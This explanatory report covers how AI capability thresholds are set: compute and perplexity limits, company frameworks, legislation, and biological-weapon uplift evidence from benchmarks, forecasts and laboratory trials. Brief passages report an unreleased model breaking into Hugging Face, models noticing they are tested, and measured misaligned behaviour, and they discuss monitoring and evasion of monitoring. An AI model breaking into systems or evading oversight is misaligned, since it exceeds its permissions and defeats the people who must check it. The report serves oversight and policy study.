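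This kind of computing is growing quickly. The research group Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The difference suggests that the same hardware can now do nearly twice as much of this work.

Altering an existing model takes even less computation. By the rule of thumb, training the same 100-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10^19 operations, about 1/150,000 of the original training. That can be enough to change which requests an open-weight model refuses.

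Some military systems need very little computation. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of parameters, on hardware about a fourteenth as powerful as a leading Nvidia chip. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Biological design tools are often small too, which is why the 2023 order had a lower threshold for them.

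Gupta and Reddie would define a weaponised AI system by its intended use or by what it can immediately do, and would measure that with regularly updated tests. This would cover small systems and leave out large harmless ones. But regulators can test only a system that already exists and that someone is willing to hand over, so they would lose the early warning that made computing power attractive as a measure.

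### Measuring prediction instead

OpenAI's leaders proposed a different measure in November 2026. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage it hasn't trained on and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

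log-perplexity = −(average of the logarithms of those probabilities)

Perplexity is the exponential of this number. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Log-perplexity, usually called the loss, is also the error that Kaplan's team measured in 2020. The proposal therefore replaces estimating prediction skill from computation with measuring it directly.

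OpenAI measured 13 of its models on text from its own codebase, where lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The same post reports that OpenAI's models began producing major results in mathematics at around 0.76. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, found that the score had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change is partly an artefact of measurement.

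Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. At the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, an unreleased OpenAI model that scored 0.732 in November would be less than three months from 0.70. Under the limits he calls for, developers would promise not to pass an agreed score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He didn't propose a first limit (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, called for companies to agree on limits of this general kind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

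A limit based on perplexity avoids one of the problems with a limit based on computation. If a more efficient method teaches a model the same amount with a sixth of the computation, the model's perplexity is the same, so better algorithms don't help it evade the limit. Developers can also measure perplexity after pretraining, before reinforcement learning has made the model easy to use.

Kaplan agrees that it is an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. One reason is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with each model's ability on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

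| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is too easy to distort. A developer could worsen the score without harming the finished product by changing the final phase of pretraining or adding other training goals. Customers don't buy a model for its perplexity, so the developer would lose almost nothing. But to look weaker on tests of the finished model, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

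Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might behave worse. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, scores for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against the developer's intentions, fell with model size, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence because it covers only four models, and Kaplan acknowledges that the largest was also the most likely to notice it was being tested. The table supports his case much more strongly.

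Prediction error is also hard to compare between companies because developers divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which makes each one easier to predict. Anthropic's best released model scores 0.237 on Anthropic's own measure, but we can't tell from that whether it predicts text better than an OpenAI model that scores 0.76. Testers could fix much of this by giving every model the same unseen text and measuring the error per character.

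A common scale would still not show whether a model could help with a weapon. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and two models that predict text equally well may contain very different amounts of information about virology. Kaplan wants to keep the loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of finished models and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The tests would include whether models can evade monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, where they could check the results.

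### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds say that critics expect too much of the thresholds. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that computation should serve as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. The precautions a developer has to take would then depend on tests and other evidence. A filter can be crude as long as it takes little effort and works early, and counting operations meets both conditions. The European law comes fairly close to this design, because a developer can contest the presumption of risk and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold.

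This answers the complaint that large models may be harmless, since examining a model costs little compared with training it. It answers the complaint about efficiency less well, because nobody examines a model that the filter misses. To offset a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, regulators would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two, and the filter would soon select more models than anyone could examine.

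Regulators could instead count all the computation a company uses. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A company-wide threshold would probably still identify the leading developers even if no single training run was especially large. It would not identify a small group that downloads an open-weight model and alters it, so regulators would have to examine that model before its developer releases it.

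## Capability thresholds written by AI companies and legislators

After a compute threshold singles out a model for closer attention, someone still has to find out what the model can do. The largest AI companies have written policies with capability thresholds for this purpose. Each threshold describes a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, at which the company says it will take extra precautions. Legislators now require some companies to publish and follow these policies, but mostly let the companies choose the thresholds and judge when a model has crossed one.

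### From a description to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with the harm the company wants to prevent, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It then describes the abilities that would make such harm much more likely. Its High threshold covers models that significantly increase an existing danger, and its Critical threshold covers models that could create a new kind of danger.

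Before releasing a model, staff run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses a request, since a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals. They choose in advance a score for each test that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of senior staff, reviews the scores and any doubts about the tests. It can then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, for example by outside experts or in a laboratory.

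The safeguards depend on that conclusion. A High model needs strong protection against misuse before OpenAI releases it, and against theft while OpenAI develops it. A Critical model needs safeguards against all the associated risks during development, and OpenAI must halt further work until it has specified those safeguards. The committee only advises OpenAI's leaders, who can reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees the leaders.

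The tests cover less than the thresholds do. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses the results to estimate a model's chemical weapons capability too, so it could miss a model that was unusually good at chemistry. OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear weapons, because fully studying how to build them requires access to classified information.

### Three companies' thresholds

The table below compares three companies' biological and chemical thresholds. Anthropic's come from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's wording.

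| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0, September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower threshold** | | | |
| Actor | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| Weapons | Known | Known | Not specified |
| What counts | Ability to "significantly help" | Ability to give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
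| Baseline | None stated | Tools available in 2021 | "Without generative AI" (stated for cyber) |
| **Upper threshold** | | | |
| Actor | Well-funded team with recent PhDs | An expert, or the model itself with laboratory equipment | No upper threshold |
| Weapons | Novel, with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Novel for the expert, regulated or novel for the model alone | |
| What counts | Ability to replace a world-leading specialist | Ability to enable the expert or do all the work | |
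| Baseline | For example, the AI models of 2023 | None stated | |
| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Google's internal governance bodies |

OpenAI may soon change its capability thresholds. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its safety framework because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. In September, OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds to classify a new model.

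All three lower thresholds seem to describe a person or group with limited skill or resources getting real help with a weapon. Anterola and colleagues think common rules would be easiest to agree on for these thresholds. They add that the companies agree only in their wording, since each relies on different tests.

The baseline matters because a company that compares each new model with whatever is already on the market may find every time that the new one adds only a little, even as the total help available to an attacker grows from year to year. OpenAI avoids this by using a fixed baseline of 2021, so everything that chatbots have added since then counts. Anthropic uses a similar fixed date for its upper threshold, but doesn't specify what "significantly" is relative to in its lower one.

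Google DeepMind's threshold, unlike the other two, is based on expected harm. If a model could teach a novice to make a weapon but very few novices would try, a company might conclude that the additional expected harm was small. The same model would cross OpenAI's High threshold, which depends only on what the model can do.

None of the three thresholds specifies how many people the model must help. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. The proportion determines whether a test is feasible. If the threshold were half of all novices, a company could rule out with 95 per cent confidence that its model had reached it by testing five novices and seeing all of them fail, because a model that enabled half of novices would produce that result only about 3 per cent of the time. If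 the threshold were 0.01 per cent, the company would need to see about 30,000 novices fail without a single success.

Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights have tried to supply such missing definitions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) specifies, before testing begins, who counts as a non-expert, which attacks are in scope and what result counts as uplift. For biology, a participant must have passed at least one relevant college-level course but not have finished a degree in the subject. The attack must be meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and uplift is measured against an ordinary search engine.

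One study compared three groups. The first planned without an AI model and then revised its plans with it, the second never used it, and the third used it from the start. This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

Their method makes the decision much easier to check, although graders judged written plans, not whether anyone could carry them out. Amazon and Anthropic could still get different answers about the same model without either making a mistake, because someone with a finished biology degree would be too expert for Amazon's study but fits Anthropic's description of a person with a basic technical background.

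### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

In May 2025 Anthropic provisionally treated its model Claude Opus 4 as having crossed the lower threshold, because the company's tests could no longer rule that out. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5 as High in August as a precaution, while stating that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice create a biological weapon. In November Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold.

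These decisions led Anthropic to adopt protections including separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find ways around the screening, and stronger security against theft. Anthropic has kept these protections for its later models and promises to maintain or improve them.

The decisions also changed what a crossing means. In 2025 the companies announced that they were no longer confident that a dangerous ability was absent, whereas the original policies suggested that they would announce having found one. The new rule is cautious, but it makes the date of the announcement a poor record of when the technology became dangerous. A model can fail the rule because it is more capable than the last one or because the tests are too weak to show that it isn't. In 2026 OpenAI first said that it could not rule out Critical cyber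 ability in a model called Astra, and its *Path to Astra* then confirmed the crossing on 1 September.

Now that the lower biological threshold has been triggered as a precaution, attention has moved to the wording of the upper one. Until May 2026, Anthropic's upper threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In its April safety report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that many existing models already gave such teams significant help in the literal sense. It thought a literal reading did not match the risk it was worried about, said the model had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably change the wording.

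The new wording took effect on 26 May. To meet the threshold, a model now has to replace the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to a novel weapon, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This describes the danger better than significant help to an expert, which a good textbook also provides. Anthropic also lowered the required level of harm from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level. But the new test of ability is much harder to meet than the old one, and Anthropic, which rewrote the threshold, also had to decide whether it had crossed it.

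### Anthropic's move from tests to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. Anthropic decided to drop them in October 2024, according to the list of changes in its 2026 policy, although Anterola and colleagues describe the 2026 policy as the first without them. From then on, staff had to make a case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic justified the change by saying that fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

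On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its policy. Earlier versions listed the controls that each level of ability would require. The new version calls for a "strong argument" that people will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. It does not specify which tests would support that argument or, for future levels of ability, which precautions would be enough.

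Anthropic previously promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The rewritten policy now presents the most demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that some of these measures used to be unilateral commitments, but that the company still promises at least its existing protections at both the biological and chemical thresholds.

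Anthropic argues that pausing alone could leave the least careful companies in front. It promises to delay models capable enough to automate AI research if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards and it doesn't. Between those cases, as in a close race, the decision is a matter of judgement.

To compensate, the company publishes more of its reasoning. It promises a risk report every three to six months, an unredacted version for at least 200 employees, and comments from outside reviewers in some cases. The company must get an outside review only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and also leaves out important information. Crossing a biological threshold doesn't require a review, although an independent trust that helps oversee the company can ask for one.

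A company can draw on everything it knows to make a strong argument about risk, while a fixed test measures only what its designers thought to include. But outsiders can check whether a model scored above 80 per cent much more easily than they can judge the strength of an argument. Anthropic admits that one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

### Attempts, success and harm

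Anterola and colleagues propose to make thresholds comparable by translating them into expected harm. For each way of carrying out an attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this once with AI and once without it, and add up the differences across all kinds of attack. They then multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers, less than 1 if only vetted customers can use it, and possibly more than 1 if the weights are open.

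Because an attacker has to complete every stage, the probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each one:

probability of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

Each number is the chance of completing a stage for someone who has already completed the earlier ones. Take an invented attack with five stages, each with a probability of 0.5. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. Now suppose that AI raises some of the stages to 0.9:

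| Stages raised from 0.5 to 0.9 | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| One | 6% |
| Two | 10% |
| Three | 18% |
| Four | 33% |
| All five | 59% |

Raising the first of the five stages adds about 2.5 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success, while raising the last by the same amount adds 26. Testers who find that a model is excellent at one stage therefore learn little about the danger unless they also know about the other four. If one stage had a probability of only 0.01, the attacker's chance would still be less than 1 per cent even if all the others were raised to 0.9.

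The other two quantities can also grow. Suppose there is one attempt every ten years and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. If each of the five stages has a 0.5 probability of success, the expected harm is about three deaths a year. If each has a 0.9 probability, it is 59. If the better odds also doubled the number of attempts, it would be 118.

Multiplying in this way can also understate the risk. Anterola and colleagues point out that an attacker may have several ways of completing a stage and needs only one to work. If three independent ways each have a 30 per cent chance of working, the attacker has a 66 per cent chance of completing the stage. An assessor who considered only one of them would judge the whole attack to be less than half as likely as it is.

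The researchers found enough data on cyber attacks to propose a common threshold, based on whether a model can complete a long simulated break-in, but they could not justify a number for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are no useful figures for how often people attempt them. Nobody has observed how often attackers get through every stage, and the number of casualties is also hypothetical. Experts can estimate the probability of success at each stage, but there is no record of past attacks to check their estimates against.

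They also looked for a biological test that left models room to improve, had been confirmed by people outside the company, and covered every stage from idea to attack, but found none. Many tests measure knowledge and planning, where leading models already score near the top, while fewer measure the practical stages that hold attackers back. None of the indicators they examined measured delivery directly.

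The researchers offer a specification for a future biology threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage and how unsure they are, and a computer would combine the estimates in thousands of simulated scenarios. The threshold might apply if the probability of success at least doubled in a tenth of those scenarios, provided the gains came in the stages that are now hardest. They warn that automation is already making some of these stages easier, so the estimates would soon go out of date.

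This finding is a particular problem for Google DeepMind, because "additional expected harm at severe scale" is the quantity that Anterola and colleagues could not calculate. The company's conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro must therefore rest largely on expert judgement. Applying the thresholds based on ability doesn't require estimating how many people would attempt an attack, but it still requires determining whether a model's help is enough to get someone through the hardest stages.

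### What the law requires

The companies' thresholds began as voluntary policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless they took adequate precautions. The commitments did not include specific thresholds. When METR compared twelve companies' policies in 2025, nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

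California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act turned part of this into law. Both treat a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California's law requires the harm to come from a single incident.

This threshold is much lower than the companies' own. An attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe in California but would fall far short of OpenAI's "thousands". OpenAI therefore keeps a second document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and explains that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also uses separate documents to comply with such laws. A company can thus judge the same model against both its own definition of catastrophe and a legislature's.

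The Californian definition determines which risks a company must address but does not limit how capable a model may be. Anterola and colleagues note that the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for falling short of a common standard. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because precise commitments are easier to break.

Developers can choose to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter must define risk levels, including for biological and chemical weapons, and say in advance which levels they would accept. They must also send the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model it covers. Companies still set their own thresholds, but officials can read and question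 their reasoning.

Members of the US Congress want to go further. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer described three major proposals as of 4 December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The proposals differ in how much they would involve the government. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

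### Who should declare a crossing

The best argument for leaving the decision to companies is that they have the model first. They can test it during training, turn off its refusals and give it the best tools, while an outside body has to wait for access. They can also revise their rules faster than a legislature can. Anthropic amended its policy four times between April and July 2026.

Thresholds have also led companies to act against their short-term interests. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold after it found that Astra might be Critical and another unreleased model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A written threshold can matter even when nobody enforces it. In April 2026, OpenAI rated its model GPT-5.5 High for cyber attacks and introduced the safeguards its framework required. Claude Mythos Preview did better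 than GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack but triggered no formal step because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

Part of the case against letting companies judge their own models is financial. Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold can delay a product and make it more expensive to run. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 per cent more computing power. The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold are also responsible for the company's revenue, and when the evidence is unclear they can, without lying, choose the interpretation that costs the company less.

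Competition can also push companies to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI's framework lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must disclose the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other company. These conditions would prevent a sudden collapse in standards, but safeguards could still end up weak everywhere if companies are only slightly more careful than the least careful developer. Anthropic requires its board and the trust to approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with other companies.

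Companies can also misjudge their own models in good faith. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much effort a company puts into its assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

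Both companies accept that others should have a larger role. Anthropic's policy suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company also wants to require structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it is still writing the rules.

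A public regulator would have less reason to favour the company, but it would start with the same limited evidence about biology. Because no test gives a clear answer, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. An official with the power to block dangerous models would have to show that a model was dangerous, whereas under a rule that requires approval, the developer would have to show that it was safe enough. In May 2025, Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was either dangerous or safe enough, so the first rule would probably have allowed its release and the second would probably have delayed it.

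## What tests, forecasts and trials show about AI and biological weapons

Companies use evidence ranging from written tests to months-long laboratory trials to judge their models against biological thresholds. AI models now outscore specialist virologists on the written tests. In the largest published laboratory trial, novices with AI models finished the main tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. These results are compatible, and much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is over how much weight to give each.

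### Written tests

Researchers at the American non-profit SecureBio and elsewhere published the best known of these benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test, in April 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which are mostly about why an experiment failed and what to do next. They left out explicitly hazardous material.

Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it includes every true statement and no false ones, so even specialists get low scores. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 attempts on a question with four statements, and about once in a thousand on one with ten. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up, but could not ask a colleague or an AI model. Chan and colleagues report that the virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while the best model, OpenAI's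 o3, scored 43.8 per cent.

Models that anyone can download have since caught up. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's own, Beam, on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the test. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 per cent. We can't compare this directly with o3's score, because Reflection AI left out the other 172 questions, which involve images. But experts scored 21.1 per cent on the text-only questions, almost the same as on the original test, so those questions are probably about as hard.

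Reflection AI ran three other written tests from SecureBio, with similar results:

| Test | Questions | Expert score for comparison | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% |

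The expert scores in the last three rows are slightly above a typical expert's score. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with organisms that biosecurity experts worry about, even the lowest-scoring of the 13 models got 48.3 per cent.

Another SecureBio benchmark, ABC-Bench, gives a model software tools and a job with several steps, such as planning how a laboratory could assemble a piece of DNA. Three of the open-weight models succeeded at the DNA task in every attempt, although the test had only ten DNA sequences. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory experiments in which a robot followed instructions written by an OpenAI model and assembled the DNA correctly each time.

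### What a test can show after models have beaten the experts

A score of 56 per cent leaves plenty of room for improvement, so the virology test can still distinguish a strong model from a weak one. But it has lost its main use in safety decisions. When models did worse than experts, a company could argue that a model that couldn't answer questions about laboratory problems was unlikely to be much help with them. A high score doesn't show that a model would be much help, because someone still has to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and do the laboratory work.

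The test is still useful for showing when an ability has spread to open-weight models. Developers can also use it to check whether their attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model have worked.

Beam came first of the 13 models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, with about twice the expert score. Reflection AI nevertheless rated its biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model adds no material danger beyond comparable open-weight models. That argument is reasonable for a single release, since anyone denied Beam could have downloaded GLM-5.2, which scored 60.7 per cent. But the baseline shifts as new open-weight models are released. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools of 2021.

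### Forecasts that events overtook

No test directly measures the chance of an attack, so some researchers have asked people to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 per cent. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent when the experts assumed that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

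Most of those surveyed expected AI to reach that milestone after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio checked in April 2025, they found that o3 had already reached it. The institute published the survey three months later.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk had already increased fivefold. The extra 1.2 percentage points would mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. But a later survey by the same institute suggests that experts did not react this way. After o3 had passed the milestone, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people about the risk in 2028, and the median answer was also 0.3 per cent.

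The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were different and the later survey defined an epidemic slightly more broadly. Still, the simplest explanation is that the first group had imagined the milestone arriving in the 2030s, along with many other advances in AI and laboratory equipment, so it was less significant when it came early and without them.

The forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the later survey, a quarter were at or below 0.005 per cent and a quarter were at or above 1 per cent, which is 200 times higher. A government could find an expert forecast to justify almost any policy.

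The experts agreed more about what would help. The median expert in the first survey put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if governments and companies also kept AI models closed and strongly protected against misuse, and made screening of DNA customers and their orders compulsory. Open-weight models have already made the first precaution harder to achieve.

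### Trials in which people write plans

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who don't. In the earliest trials, researchers asked both groups to plan a biological attack on paper.

In a study published in 2024, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Experts judged how viable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. If the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least this large 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64). With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and it tested models from summer 2023.

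OpenAI's trial in 2024 had 100 participants, half biologists with doctorates and half students. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 added 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. This was weak evidence that trained people gain more from a model than beginners do, and few later trials have tested this.

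In 2025 Anthropic ran small trials in which novices spent longer on plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for those using only the internet. Partly because of this result, Anthropic released the model with extra protections. In an earlier trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

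Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI companies, and SecureBio tested novices on benchmarks instead of attack plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biological problems, in some cases for up to 13 hours. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison.

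This is the strongest published evidence of uplift on written work, but only ten people answered the multiple-choice and written questions, and none had a scientific background. The comparison with experts also somewhat favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had at most half an hour per question.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them, because the novices asked poor questions or overruled correct answers. A trial's results therefore depend on the user's skill as well as the model, and could change as people get better at using AI, even if the model stays the same. Almost 90 per cent of participants also said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information, despite the models' safeguards.

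### Amazon's large planning trial

The study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, published in July 2026, was much larger. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, about 140 of them for biology. They tested a model that Amazon had not yet released.

What the researchers call generative uplift is how much better the plans were when people had the model from the start than when they had only a search engine. Revisionist uplift is how much people improved their search-engine plans by revising them with the model the next day.

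In at least one field, the model made one kind of plan significantly better and the other significantly worse. A study that measured only one kind could have missed this.

Between four and six experts graded each plan. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both comparisons. They also used a stricter test of significance because they were comparing many grades. These rules make false positives unlikely but also make a modest effect easier to miss.

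Only radiological weapons met the standard. The experts rated 19 per cent of the model's instruction in biology as at least as good as an expert's, compared with 69 per cent in chemistry. On average, they gave biological plans written with the model about a 7 per cent chance of leading to a successful release.

Amazon then trained the model to refuse more of the relevant requests and strengthened its filters. When the researchers repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the limits for radiological weapons. The first result is the better guide to what someone could do if they got around these protections.

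### Ten people at Los Alamos

A person who writes a highly graded plan may still be unable to carry it out. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) began to test this ability at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

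On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. If ChatGPT had made no difference, chance would have given its users a lead at least this large about 26 per cent of the time on the first attempt and half the time after the second. Expert staff helped anyone who got stuck, which would have made the two groups' results more alike.

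The researchers learned more from watching the participants. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The o1 model largely avoided this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should focus on how AI helps or misleads people rather than depend on tests of statistical significance. That makes sense for a study of ten people, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model would still want to know how large the effect was.

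### The Active Site trial

Active Site, another American non-profit, tried to measure how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site randomly chose 77 of them to have access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 could use only the internet, with chatbots blocked.

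The participants worked alone towards five goals that together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core goals were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The organisers gave participants a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

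Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It became significant when the researchers counted only people who attended nearly every session, but excluding people after a trial has begun makes the comparison less reliable. People with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

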